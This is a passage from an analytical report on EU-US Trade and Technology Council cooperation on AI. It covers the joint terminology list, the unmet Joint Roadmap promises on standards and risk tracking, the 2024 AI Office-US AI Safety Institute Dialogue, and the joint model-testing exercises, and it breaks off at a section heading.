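| Outsiders commented and the definition stayed the same | 17 |
| Nobody commented | 24 |

The two groups of 24 terms do not overlap. Robustness, safety and reliability were not amended, so all three keep their 2023 wording.

The experts also added 13 terms, although they mention only nine new ones in their account of the method. They marked the other four, "AI system", "training data", "life cycle of an AI system" and "deep fake", with an asterisk that they did not explain. Three of these were on the pending list under practically the same names, and "AI system" corresponds to "artificial intelligence" there, so only the other nine were new proposals.

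That left 37 pending terms, including risk, harm, incident, validation and testing data. The experts did not list them again or say when they might return to them. By then the legislative reason for leaving them pending had become much weaker. The European Parliament had adopted the AI Act's text in March 2024, and the experts cited that text as their source for "deep fake" even though the member states had not yet formally approved it. The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to the definition in NIST's framework.

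The second edition has only the new and amended definitions, so readers who want the whole vocabulary of 78 terms need both editions. It lists "deep learning" as amended but doesn't give the new wording. It also omits the separate EU and US columns, so readers can no longer see where the two sides' definitions differed.

Many of the new definitions are better, though. The 2023 definition of a "model" was a function that takes features and "predicts labels", which describes a program that sorts applications but not a chatbot that writes text. The 2024 definition covers any transformation of inputs into outputs, including predicting the next word. The description of large language models as "generative or discriminatory" was also removed. "Discriminatory" was apparently a slip for "discriminative", the usual technical term for models that classify things.

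Several additions reflect the ministers' decision in 2023 to put more emphasis on generative AI. They include "prompt" and "confabulation", the experts' preferred word for what most people call hallucination. The most useful addition for testers is probably "data leakage", which occurs when a model's training data contain information the model is supposed to work out for itself. If the solutions to the 100 hacking exercises had been online when the developer collected its training data, the chatbot might remember them. Its high score would then show little about how it would do against an unfamiliar target.

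The second edition also names the six experts who did the work and the five people who supported them, as the consumer groups had asked. Three of the experts came from NIST and one from DG CONNECT. The other two were Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and Gry Hasselbalch of InTouchAI.eu. Both editions base their definition of "human-centric AI" partly on a book by Hasselbalch.

### Did silence mean agreement?

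The experts interpreted the lack of comments on 24 terms as "evidence of an emerging consensus" in the transatlantic AI community. This is their strongest claim for the list, and the numbers do not support it well.

Suppose each of the 34 contributors had commented on two of the 65 terms, chosen at random. Each contributor would skip a given term with probability 63/65, so all 34 would skip it with probability (63/65)^34, or about 0.35. About 22 terms would then have no comments. That is close to the 24 the experts observed, although the example assumes no agreement about any term.

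Whether chance explains the 24 terms that received no comments depends on how many terms each contributor commented on. If each had commented on five random terms, chance would leave only about four without comments, and 24 would mean that contributors had concentrated on certain terms and avoided others. The experts did not report the average number of terms per contributor. They published the comments, without names, in a spreadsheet on a CEPS site that the second edition links to.

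Even a clear pattern of avoidance would have more than one explanation. People may skip a definition because they agree with it or because they don't care about it, and few would spend much time on an entry such as "structured data". A lack of comments would be stronger evidence of agreement if all 34 contributors had checked every entry. If a tenth of such careful readers objected to a definition, the chance that none of the 34 would object is only about 3%. But the call did not require contributors to read the whole list, so someone who knew only about bias could comment on that entry and ignore the rest.

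The experts had also excluded the most contentious terms before asking for comments. They did not count comments on "risk" or "artificial intelligence" because those terms were pending. Any consensus on the remaining terms would therefore be little guide to the disagreements that had made the exercise necessary. The 41 terms that drew comments, 63% of the list, are probably a better guide to opinion.

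### Later use of the definitions

There is little sign that any later law, standard or guideline adopted the joint definitions. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, published in July 2024, three months after the second edition, includes terminology among the subjects that most urgently needed standards. It calls ISO/IEC 22989 the "critical starting point" and mentions the TTC's list, along with academic papers and the OECD's work, as thinking that standards writers could draw upon. The plan treats the list as a useful reference but gives it no special standing, even though NIST had supplied half of the list's authors.

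NIST also listed AI red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, among the concepts that needed more clarity in existing standards. The TTC's experts had defined "red-team" in 2023 and left the definition unchanged in 2024. But that definition comes from computer security and describes a group that imitates an attacker against an organisation's defences. It does not explain what it means to red-team a model, which the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to do.

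The AI Act and the joint list overlap most clearly in their definitions of "AI system". In the joint definition, an AI system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A second sentence adds that systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The Act's definition, as quoted in a glossary that working groups compiled for the Oregon Legislature, is almost the same. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, where the system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness".

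This agreement did not originate with the TTC, whose experts copied their definition from the OECD. Colorado's 2024 law on AI uses the OECD's first sentence almost word for word, so the OECD's wording reached an American state without the TTC's help. Federal wording differed more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", a phrase missing from both the Act and the joint list.

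The experts noted that they had derived the joint list's definition of "training data" from the Act. It covers data that developers use to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and gives a neural network's weights as an example of such parameters. The final Act has the same definition without the example, so the two definitions cover the same data.

Oregon's glossary is one example of what American officials consulted when they needed definitions after 2023. Its ten or so entries for "AI system" come from the OECD, ISO, NIST, the EU, the executive order and various state laws, but none comes from the TTC. Its NIST entry for "accountability" uses the text in the US column of the 2023 list, not the joint version that the experts wrote to replace it. In earlier working notes for the Oregon Legislature, the drafters also extended the EU's definition of "training data" and rewrote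 NIST's definition of "AI system", explaining that they "didn't care for the original".

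## Promises and results on standards, measurement tools and risk tracking

The joint definitions had little influence, but they are public. The other two expert groups, one on standards and tools and one on risks, published far less. The Joint Roadmap gave them six main tasks, and the public record shows progress on only one. The experts mapped each side's role in writing standards, but no public copy is known.

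### The report from Luleå

In their joint statement from Luleå of 31 May 2023, the ministers announced that all three expert groups were at work (White House, 2023). The only result they reported besides the list of terms was that the groups had "mapped the respective involvement" of the two sides in standardisation, to identify AI standards of mutual interest.

The ministers did not say which standards bodies the mapping covered or what it showed. The Roadmap had called for an analysis of the international standards that interested either side and an assessment of how much each side contributed to writing them. The ministers' wording fits the assessment better than the analysis, and choosing standards to work on was still a goal. *Key Takeaways from the TTC Ministerial in Sweden* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted the mapping among the first "tangible results",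 but its description closely follows the ministers' own sentence, so it is hardly independent evidence.

For the group on risks, the ministers had only a plan to develop a "catalogue of existing and emergent risks". The Roadmap's drafters had replaced the word "catalogue" with "tracker", and its return may be accidental. But a catalogue is easier to produce, because experts can write it once, while a tracker needs staff to keep adding cases.

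The ministers did not mention the shared hub or joint benchmarks. When officials from NIST and the European Commission presented the Roadmap to outside groups before the meeting, they had already put off the hub to "the longer term", according to the Commission's summary.

The main change at Luleå was a "special emphasis on generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before the date on the final Roadmap. CSIS noted that AI experts and industry leaders released a statement about the risk of extinction just as the ministers gathered. The new emphasis was reasonable, but it made the experts' work harder. A tester can mark the output of a program that sorts job applications as right or wrong, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in many ways, so testers also need a method for judging answers, and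 the two sides would have had to agree on one. The ministers announced no deadline or money for the extra work.

Officials also had a competing project, a voluntary code of conduct for AI. They began drafting it on the second day in Luleå, and Vestager hoped to present it to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies.

### The January 2024 meeting

In November 2023, almost a year after the Roadmap, the working group on technology standards was still asking outsiders where the EU and US should cooperate. It held an event in Washington on standards for emerging technologies in general, with over 50 people attending in person and 150 online. Sixteen of them gave short statements, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary*.

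The ministers met again on 30 January 2024. They had not planned a joint declaration, according to Agence Europe's preview, *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, towards further work rather than announcements*, so each side issued its own account. The White House's *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial Meeting* (2024) records that the US co-chairs "noted progress" on the Roadmap and resolved to keep promoting interoperability, but it names no new product. The Commission's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, does not mention the Roadmap. On AI, it welcomes the G7's guiding principles and the finished code of conduct.

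AI governance took up much of the discussion, so this was not for lack of interest. Vestager and Raimondo acknowledged that they approached AI governance differently, according to Agence Europe's *EU hopes to maintain EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Vestager said the TTC gave them a forum to "complain about each other, but in a constructive manner". She highlighted a warning system for semiconductor shortages and a charging standard for electric trucks as successes.

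Breton and the US secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, made one new commitment on AI that day, outside the expert groups. They agreed to start joint work on the secure use of AI in critical infrastructure and on the cybersecurity of AI models, as IEU Monitoring also records. This touched on the third group's subject but belonged to a separate programme on cyber resilience.

In April 2024, the ministers still spoke of "making progress with the implementation" of the Roadmap, according to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council.

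### The six promises against the record

| Promise in the Joint Roadmap | Evidence of delivery | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape analysis of international standards | Partial: ministers reported a mapping of each side's involvement; no public copy found | 31 May 2023 |
| List of standards of common interest | None found; ministers described it as the goal of the mapping | – |
| Criteria for choosing tools | None found | – |
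| Shared hub of metrics and methods | None found | – |
| Tracker of existing and emerging risks | None found; ministers announced a plan for a catalogue | 31 May 2023 (plan only) |
| Joint benchmarks and evaluations | None found from the expert groups | – |

The missing items do not appear in the ministers' statements of May 2023 and April 2024, in either side's account of the January meeting, or in the European Commission's official list of the TTC's achievements, *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024). Their absence from the Commission's list is weak evidence, because that list also omits the published list of terms.

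An April 2025 copy of the European Commission's document page for the working group lists ten entries, mostly position papers from companies and interest groups. The only official document about AI among them is the one-page summary of the stakeholder event, although the list may continue on further pages. This is consistent with a November 2024 review by the German Marshall Fund (2024), a transatlantic think tank, which named only the terminology and the Roadmap as the AI group's releases.

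The experts may have produced drafts that they never released, but outsiders had little chance of finding out. On the European Commission's site for the working group, one member asked when the next meeting was and where to find the minutes of the last one. Consumer organisations had asked in February 2023 for the members and mandates of all three groups to be made public. The group on terms named its members in 2024, but none of the sources above lists the members of the other two.

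Secrecy doesn't fully explain this, though, because the same working group did publish a mapping on digital identity, the systems people use to prove who they are online. At Luleå the ministers promised to compare the two sides' approaches, with the next ministerial meeting as the target. A draft was open for comment by January 2024, and by April the two governments had released a report. According to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, the report compares definitions, levels of assurance and references to international standards in NIST's guidelines and the EU's regulation on electronic identification.

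The digital identity experts had the advantage of a target date and two finished texts to compare. The AI experts had neither, because the Roadmap set no dates and the AI Act was still changing.

In *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI*, consumer groups wanted the hub to favour metrics that had undergone peer review and public comment, and were wary of metrics from the large AI companies. They thought the risk tracker could help regulators classify a technology as high-risk and, in extreme cases, lead to its withdrawal from the market. Such a tracker would have been far more useful to European regulators, but much harder for the US government to accept, because listing a risk could have cost an American company its European sales.

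The groups asked who would carry out the tests, which the Roadmap does not specify. They wanted independent third parties to do it, because a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Who runs the tests also affects interoperability. If an American developer tests its own chatbot and a European authority hires an outside laboratory, their scores may differ even on the same 100 hacking exercises, because the developer can choose the most flattering settings.

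### Why standards were harder to align than words

A handful of experts could complete the list of terms by themselves, but they could not write a standard that way, because the organisations that write standards are largely independent of governments. ISO's members are national standards bodies. The American member is a private non-profit, and the EU has no vote of its own. Many other countries take part, and the consumer groups pointed out that some of them do not share the democratic values the Roadmap invokes.

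The two sides also use standards for different purposes. Two days after the Pittsburgh meeting, Europe's standards bodies were already trying to raise awareness of the two systems in CEN-CENELEC's *Standards one of the priority at the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2021).

In the EU, a harmonised standard supports a particular law. The Commission asks the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the law's requirements. It made this request for the AI Act on 22 May 2023, nine days before the ministers met in Luleå. Committees of experts then write a text or adapt an international one. If the Commission finds that the text covers the legal requirements, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. A company may choose another method, but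 must itself show that the method is good enough.

American standards usually have no such link to a law. Private organisations write them, with companies doing much of the work and government experts taking part alongside everyone else. Other companies adopt them because customers ask for them or because they make products work together. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council used language close to this tradition in the Roadmap, which promised to promote the "voluntary use" of international standards that are "performance-based", meaning they specify a result and leave the design to the company.

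ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, illustrates the difference. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its work with AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. An American company that sells the recruitment program from the earlier examples might seek a certificate because a large customer wants one, and the standard works well for that purpose.

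In the EU the same program is high-risk, and the AI Act requires its provider to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 management system differs from what the Act requires because the standard defines risk very broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which includes threats to the company's own goals. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess how its systems affect individuals and society, but the company largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. The provider of the recruitment program, which was wrong about 60 of 200 older applicants, could in principle record this, judge it tolerable and keep its certificate. A European regulator could not leave that judgment to the provider, so European standards writers began drafting a separate standard on quality management for the Act, prEN 18286.

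Even if the EU and the US had agreed completely on the text of ISO/IEC 42001, the EU would still have had to decide whether the standard was enough to satisfy its own law.

The phrase "international standard" is also ambiguous. The Roadmap commits both sides to World Trade Organization principles under which governments should base technical rules on international standards where appropriate. *Considering the U.S.-EU TTC Working Group on Technology Standards* (Grove and Updyke, 2021) notes that the G7 had also invoked these principles. The principles describe how a standards body should work but do not list the bodies that qualify. American officials and companies tend to count any open body with worldwide participation, including several based in the US, while Europeans mostly mean ISO and its two sister organisations for electrical technology and telecommunications. According to the European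 Commission's notes on its March 2022 information session, one business association asked for clarity on the approach to ISO.

Industry and consumer groups disagreed about how far the EU should rely on international standards. In DIGITALEUROPE's *TTC from ambition to outcome* (2022), the technology industry asked the EU and US to use them "wherever possible", including to implement the AI Act. A company could then design and test a product once for both markets. The consumer groups argued that relying on these standards would give too much influence to committees in which industry was over-represented. They accepted that standards could improve robustness and security but did not want standards writers to decide what counts as discrimination. They also feared that trade rules against "unnecessary obstacles to trade" would make strict laws harder to defend.

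Both arguments have some merit, and they conflict less than they seem to. An international standard could specify how to measure error rates for older and younger applicants, and EU law could set the largest acceptable difference. The Roadmap's plan for joint research before standardisation would have suited this approach, but no results from such research appear in the sources above either.

The TTC's success with truck charging shows how AI was different. By May 2023, three standards organisations had adopted a common system for charging heavy electric vehicles, after long cooperation between the Commission's Joint Research Centre and a US government laboratory. Engineers can check whether a plug fits and carries the right current without deciding how much unfairness a society will tolerate, whereas evaluating an AI system can depend on that decision.

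### Similar work outside the TTC

Several public resources cover parts of what the two expert groups were to build. None of them is a joint TTC product.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is the closest thing to the shared hub, but it is a separate project. The OECD runs it, and its partners include British organisations and a research institute at the University of Tokyo as well as NIST and the European Commission. The Roadmap says the hub could "augment" the OECD's work.

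Anyone can submit a tool or metric to the catalogue, and the OECD's staff review submissions. Software also searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular projects related to AI. ChatGPT labels parts of these entries, and the OECD says that a review follows. The OECD gives the threshold as the most popular 10% of projects in one passage and the top 1% in another. Popularity is a poor substitute for the peer review that the consumer groups wanted, since a fairness test may be popular because it is convenient. The OECD says it does not endorse the tools. The catalogue was still receiving entries in November 2026.

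NIST has built its own resource, the Metrology Center, which links metrics, methods and tools to the characteristics in its risk framework. Contributors submit entries through GitHub, where the review is public, and NIST estimates that submitting one takes about half an hour. One of the metrics, "change in performance accuracy", measures how far a system's accuracy falls on inputs designed to mislead it. If the recruitment program is right about 900 of 1,000 ordinary applications but only 750 of 1,000 that applicants have doctored to fool it, the change is 15 percentage points. Two laboratories could report different values for the same program, because the definition does not specify how to doctor the applications. It also sets no limit on how far accuracy may acceptably fall.

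NIST has also published tables, known as crosswalks, that compare its framework with other documents, including the proposed AI Act. These partly serve the purpose of a joint mapping, but they reflect NIST's own reading of European law, which does not bind the Commission.

The nearest equivalent to the Roadmap's risk tracker is the OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. It can show that a type of harm is already occurring, but it is much less useful for the emerging and compound risks that the tracker was also meant to cover, because these may not have caused an incident yet. The Network, an international group of government testing bodies, later ran joint tests, but it was separate and larger.

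These resources probably weakened the case for building the hub, since much of its likely content was already online. A joint hub could still have shown companies which test methods both the EU and the US would take seriously. The OECD and NIST resources list dozens of ways to test a model, but neither organization vouches for the methods it lists.

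## The 2024 Dialogue between the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute

By the spring of 2024, the EU and the US each had a public body whose job included evaluating AI models. At Leuven on 5 April, ministers announced that the EU AI Office and the US AISI would exchange scientific information directly, which they expected to help with the unfinished Joint Roadmap. The Dialogue opened in Washington three months later, and much of its first session covered watermarking and weather forecasting.

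### From a cooperation agreement to a Dialogue

Officials had first planned something firmer than a dialogue. *EU, US artificial intelligence agencies to collaborate on generative AI framework* (Brandstätter and Comte, 2024), published on 18 March, reported on a document in which Brussels and Washington planned to announce a "cooperation agreement" between the two bodies. Ten days later, *EU-US to announce 6G vision, cooperation on AI at TTC summit* (Kroet, 2024) described draft conclusions that still included the agreement. Under it, the two bodies would hold regular discussions and work towards a common framework for evaluating generative AI models. Such a framework could have set the number of tries Laboratory A and Laboratory B allow per hacking exercise, so that each could use the other's score.

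Within days, official descriptions of the cooperation included neither the agreement nor the framework. Science|Business (2024) reported that by 3 April a Commission spokesperson was describing only "scientific information exchange" on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. The ministers adopted almost the same words on 5 April.

It is unclear who removed the stronger language. Marchal's *Little by way of new developments expected at sixth meeting* reports that the Commission had prepared the draft statement and still had to negotiate it with the United States. Some member states were already complaining that it contained few concrete measures. Agence Europe's *6th EU-US Trade and Technology Council will take stock of its work* reports that the Commission had also hoped for a joint statement on limiting clean-energy subsidies, but the draft of 2 April had only three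 paragraphs on a "Clean Energy Incentives Dialogue". Both changes would fit American reluctance to make commitments of any kind so late in a presidential term, but this is only a guess, and the Commission could have had its own reasons for withdrawing the AI agreement.

### What the two bodies promised

The final commitment takes up one sentence of the ministers' statement. According to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, leaders from the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute had briefed one another on their approaches and mandates, and the two bodies "today committed to establishing a Dialogue". Its main purpose was to foster the exchange of scientific information among their "respective scientific entities and affiliates", wording that allowed others, such as the Commission's Joint Research Centre, to take part.

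The first of the ministers' three example topics was benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks like the 100 hacking exercises. Exchanging information about a benchmark could mean telling a colleague that it exists, or handing over the exercises, the scoring rules and a log of past results. Only the second would let the other laboratory repeat the test. The statement does not specify which the ministers meant.

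The other examples were potential risks and future technological trends. All three correspond to unfinished work planned in the Joint Roadmap: joint benchmarks, a risk tracker and forecasts of future risks. The ministers wrote that the cooperation would "contribute to making progress" on the Roadmap, but they did not assign any of these tasks to the Dialogue or mention the expert groups that already had them. In 2022 they had only noted that their views on regulation might differ, but they now called the Roadmap "essential to minimize divergence as appropriate" between the two sides' emerging systems of AI governance and regulation.

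European officials described the Dialogue more ambitiously than the text both sides had approved. In its press release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *EU and US continue strong trade and technology cooperation*, the Commission announced a dialogue on "developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating AI models. Under the jointly approved text, the two bodies would exchange information about benchmarks rather than develop them.

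At the press conference, Vestager predicted that the Dialogue would lead to "something much more tangible", according to *AI Roadmaps Align Between US AI Safety Institute and EU AI Office*. She considered it "somewhat broader in scope" than an agreement the United States had just made with Britain, "because it is not just testing". She said it would also cover benchmarks, methodologies and how to interpret both jurisdictions' regulatory approaches. "Not just testing" implies that testing was part of the plan, but the joint statement does not promise any.

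She had a wider range of harms in mind. Science|Business reported that her main concern was threats to individuals, such as an AI system keeping someone out of university because of their colour or refusing them a mortgage. The British had concentrated on national security at their AI summit in November 2023, including the danger that AI could help someone build biological weapons.

Raimondo said at the same press conference that the two bodies had "already launched a dialogue", and the European Commission's factsheet on the TTC (2024) lists it as "established" at Leuven. The dialogue did not hold its first session until three months later.

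### The American agreement with Britain

Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' AI safety institutes on 1 April, four days before the ministers' meeting in Leuven ended. The memorandum took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its contents.

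| | US–UK memorandum | EU–US statement at Leuven |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate document, signed by two ministers | One sentence in a wider ministerial statement |
| Start | Immediate | No date |
| Evaluation | A shared approach, including methods, infrastructure and processes | Exchange of scientific information on benchmarks |
| Joint testing | At least one exercise, on a publicly accessible model | Not mentioned |
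| Staff exchange | The institutes will explore it | Not mentioned |
| Information sharing | Across all their activities, within the limits of laws and contracts | Scientific information on topics such as benchmarks, risks and trends |

The memorandum was loosely worded. Its usual verb is "intend", and the institutes promised only to "explore" staff exchanges. But outsiders could check a year later whether the joint test had taken place. The shared approach to methods and infrastructure also directly addressed the problem of the two laboratories, because both would then test in the same way.

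On 16 April, Donelan told members of parliament that the British and American institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

The Leuven text has no equivalent to the joint test in the British agreement. It also sets no timetable, budget or rule for handling confidential information, and names no product for the two bodies to deliver. A single meeting at which each side described its preferred benchmarks would have fulfilled it. Vestager was probably right that the Dialogue could cover more subjects than the British agreement, but it required the two bodies to do much less on each.

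Neither arrangement was binding, so the difference between them was how specific their promises were. Drafters can make a non-binding text as specific as they want.

### The session of 11 July 2024

Laurie Locascio, the under secretary of commerce who directed NIST, and Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, opened the Dialogue at the Department of Commerce in Washington. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AISI, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, then led a technical discussion of "best practices, key risks and other core questions". NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three key topics: watermarking and the authentication of synthetic content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good.

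Watermarking was the topic closest to AI evaluation. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that a detector can recognise it. In one design for text, the software divides the vocabulary into two halves before it picks each word and slightly favours one of them. A human writer, who does not know the division, will use about 100 favoured words in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the detector counts 130 favoured words, the count is more than four standard deviations above the human average, and the text almost certainly came from the model.

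Now suppose someone rewrites half of the text by hand. The expected count falls to about 115, a level that roughly one human-written text in 50 would reach by chance. A detector that still flagged the text at this level would also accuse a fair number of innocent students. Anyone who evaluates a watermark therefore has to measure how often the detector catches marked text, how often it raises a false alarm and how much editing the mark survives. (Content authentication usually works differently, by attaching a record of a file's origin that software can check.)

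Academics and civil society representatives joined the session on watermarking. Afterwards the two bodies expressed "a shared interest to explore best practices and tools" for watermarking and tracing the origin of content. They also intended to promote such tools in their own work and continue exchanges on the risks of synthetic content. NIST's account includes no plan to test watermarks jointly.

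NIST gives no details of the discussion on government computing. Public bodies need large computers to test the most advanced models, so the topic could have had some bearing on evaluation. They also need them for weather modelling, which was the focus of the discussion on societal good. Officials wanted better simulations to help them anticipate environmental disasters. The participants suited this purpose and included the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the American weather service.

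The listed topics do not include benchmarks, the ministers' first example at Leuven, or tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Kelly and Sioli may have covered both when they discussed key risks, but NIST does not report any comparison of test methods or results. The two bodies also repeated their ambition to build the Network, which governments had proposed at a summit in Seoul that May.

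### The research arrangement of January 2023

The weather topic probably came from an older project. On 27 January 2023, the US State Department and DG CONNECT signed an "Administrative Arrangement on Artificial Intelligence for the Public Good". The White House's *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the New U.S.-EU Artificial* (2023) lists five fields for joint research: extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, the electric grid, and agriculture. The two sides also hoped to share their findings with countries that lacked the means to do such research, according to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023).

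The researchers would use AI to solve practical problems, which is different from evaluating AI for safety. A senior American official described the attraction as "building joint models [while] leaving data where it is", according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. One way to do this is federated learning, in which each partner trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends the other only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The partners average the changes, update the shared model and repeat. Data on American hospital patients, for example, would stay in the United States, but the partners would still need safeguards because the parameter changes can reveal something about the data. In *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work*, the German Marshall Fund considers such methods promising for partners who would not otherwise trust each other with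 sensitive data.

By the Leuven meeting, this work was further along than any work on evaluation. The ministers reported that joint working groups had set milestones for extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction. Teams from both sides had spent over 100 hours in scientific meetings in about six months, according to an official overview published that day. The weather group, whose website the ECMWF runs, had chosen two use cases in early 2024 and was exploring ways to improve forecasts of tropical cyclones.

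NIST's account of the July session does not mention the 2023 arrangement, but the two were probably connected. Viola, who had signed the arrangement, opened the Dialogue, and the State Department, the other signatory, sent experts. The ECMWF also attended, which suggests the meeting was not only about chatbot safety. The arrangement also covered computing, which may explain why government infrastructure was a topic.

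In their Leuven statement, the ministers had treated the two projects separately. The Dialogue was supposed to help with the Joint Roadmap, while the research arrangement had its own working groups and milestones. Combining them in July gave the two new bodies something to present but left less time for evaluation. Weather was also an easy subject to cooperate on, because forecasters can compare a predicted cyclone track with the storm's actual path a few days later, without needing a technology company's permission.

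### Contacts after July

The public record shows no second session of the Dialogue and no work plan, report or test result from it. The best opportunity to mention further progress came on 16 September 2024, when senior officials, including Viola, met virtually to review the TTC's work. The American officials welcomed work on the Joint Roadmap, according to the International Trade Administration's *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Deputies Meeting* (2024). The European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024) stresses the importance of continued collaboration on AI. Neither account mentions the Dialogue, which Viola had opened two months earlier.

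In December, member states' representatives on the EU's AI Board received an update on international activities. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) names Singapore, the OECD and the Council of Europe as examples, but not the United States. Such summaries are short, and officials may have exchanged emails or held calls that they never announced, but a joint test or publication would have been harder to overlook.

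The two bodies stayed in contact through the Network, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. One of the meeting's three tracks covered synthetic content, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The discussion of watermarking therefore continued in a larger group, and the Europeans and Americans no longer needed a separate session for it.

### Why the agenda was so modest

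Neither NIST nor the Commission explained the choice of topics in its published accounts. Four explanations seem plausible, though the facts surrounding each are better documented than their effect on the Dialogue.

The Commission had decided to create the AI Office less than six months before the July session, and the AI Act came into force three weeks after the session. The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* described the Office as "fully established" at about this time, but its legal establishment did not mean it had a working laboratory. Even two years later, its evaluation unit had only 36 people.

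The Americans were new to the work as well. Raimondo mentioned at Leuven that the head of her institute had been in the job for six weeks. She had still signed the memorandum with Britain a few days earlier, but the British institute was already evaluating advanced models and could bring experienced testers to a joint exercise, which the AI Office probably could not yet do. This is the most convincing of the four explanations, though no official has given it on the record.

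The two bodies' different mandates may also have limited the agenda. If the US AISI had told the AI Office that an unreleased chatbot solved 60 of 100 hacking exercises, the AI Office could later have used that figure as a reason to demand documents from the developer, which might then have refused the US AISI's next test. The US AISI therefore had good reason to keep such results out of the Dialogue, while discussing watermarks and cyclones did not carry this risk.

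Officials acknowledged that the two bodies had different mandates. The bodies' leaders had briefed each other on the difference before Leuven, and Vestager wanted the Dialogue to help each side interpret the other's approach to regulation. Officials presented the difference as something to discuss and never publicly cited it as a reason to avoid testing. It also did not prevent all testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office later ran cybersecurity tests for the Network.

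The AI Office's dealings with other institutes offer a partial comparison. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that the Office and the British institute had overlapping mandates and shared functions. They sorted possible forms of engagement into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. On that scale, the July session looks like communication, while a joint test would count as collaboration. In December 2025, the EU and Canada agreed to "deepen bilateral engagement" between the Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and left more detailed cooperation as a future possibility (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). The wording is about as cautious as at Leuven. The Office may begin this way with every partner, but the Canadian institute, like the American one, isn't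 a regulator, so the difference in mandates could still be contributing to the caution.

Confidentiality is a closely related problem, because developers share unreleased models and technical details with testers under contract, and a tester cannot simply forward them to a foreign government. The British and Americans evidently considered this, since they limited their information sharing to what laws and contracts allow. There is no comparable evidence for the Dialogue. Confidentiality would explain only part of the gap, however. The British and Americans avoided most of the difficulty by choosing a publicly accessible model for their joint test, and the Europeans could have proposed the same. Two laboratories can also compare exercises and scoring rules without revealing anything about a company's product.

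The approaching American election affected the TTC. Before the Leuven meeting, Kroet wrote that it would probably be the last because the council might not survive changes of leadership on both sides. Agence Europe's *Participants at EU-US Trade and Technology Council praise progress made* also called the council's future uncertain. According to the Commission's press release, the two sides planned to use their election season to reflect on the TTC's future while its technical work continued.

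The US election in November may have discouraged officials from starting a long programme of tests in July, but Raimondo had signed the British memorandum with the same election ahead, and Britain also held an election that year. The US election might better explain why no second session followed, although officials still had six months before the new administration took office, and both bodies were in San Francisco in November.

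## Whether the two institutes tested models together

The Network presented a joint test of an AI model at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The US AISI had helped run the test, but the EU AI Office, which also attended the meeting, apparently had not. The Network published two more joint tests over the next eight months, but the two bodies did not both run a model in either. They came closest to testing together in February 2025, when both helped analyze cybersecurity tests that the British institute had run.

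In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the reports on all three exercises to record what each member did. They found that the Americans ran models only in the first exercise and the AI Office only in the third. As of October 2026, they knew of no later published exercise. They caution that the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than other members' work, so a missing role could be unreported.

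| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two anonymised models in each strand |
| Subjects | Maths, reading, multilingual knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |
| Attempts per task | Not reported | One; ten for cybersecurity | One; ten for cybersecurity |
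| US role | Ran tests | Input on cybersecurity | None |
| EU role | None recorded | Input on cybersecurity | Ran cybersecurity tests |

### The pilot and its three sets of scores

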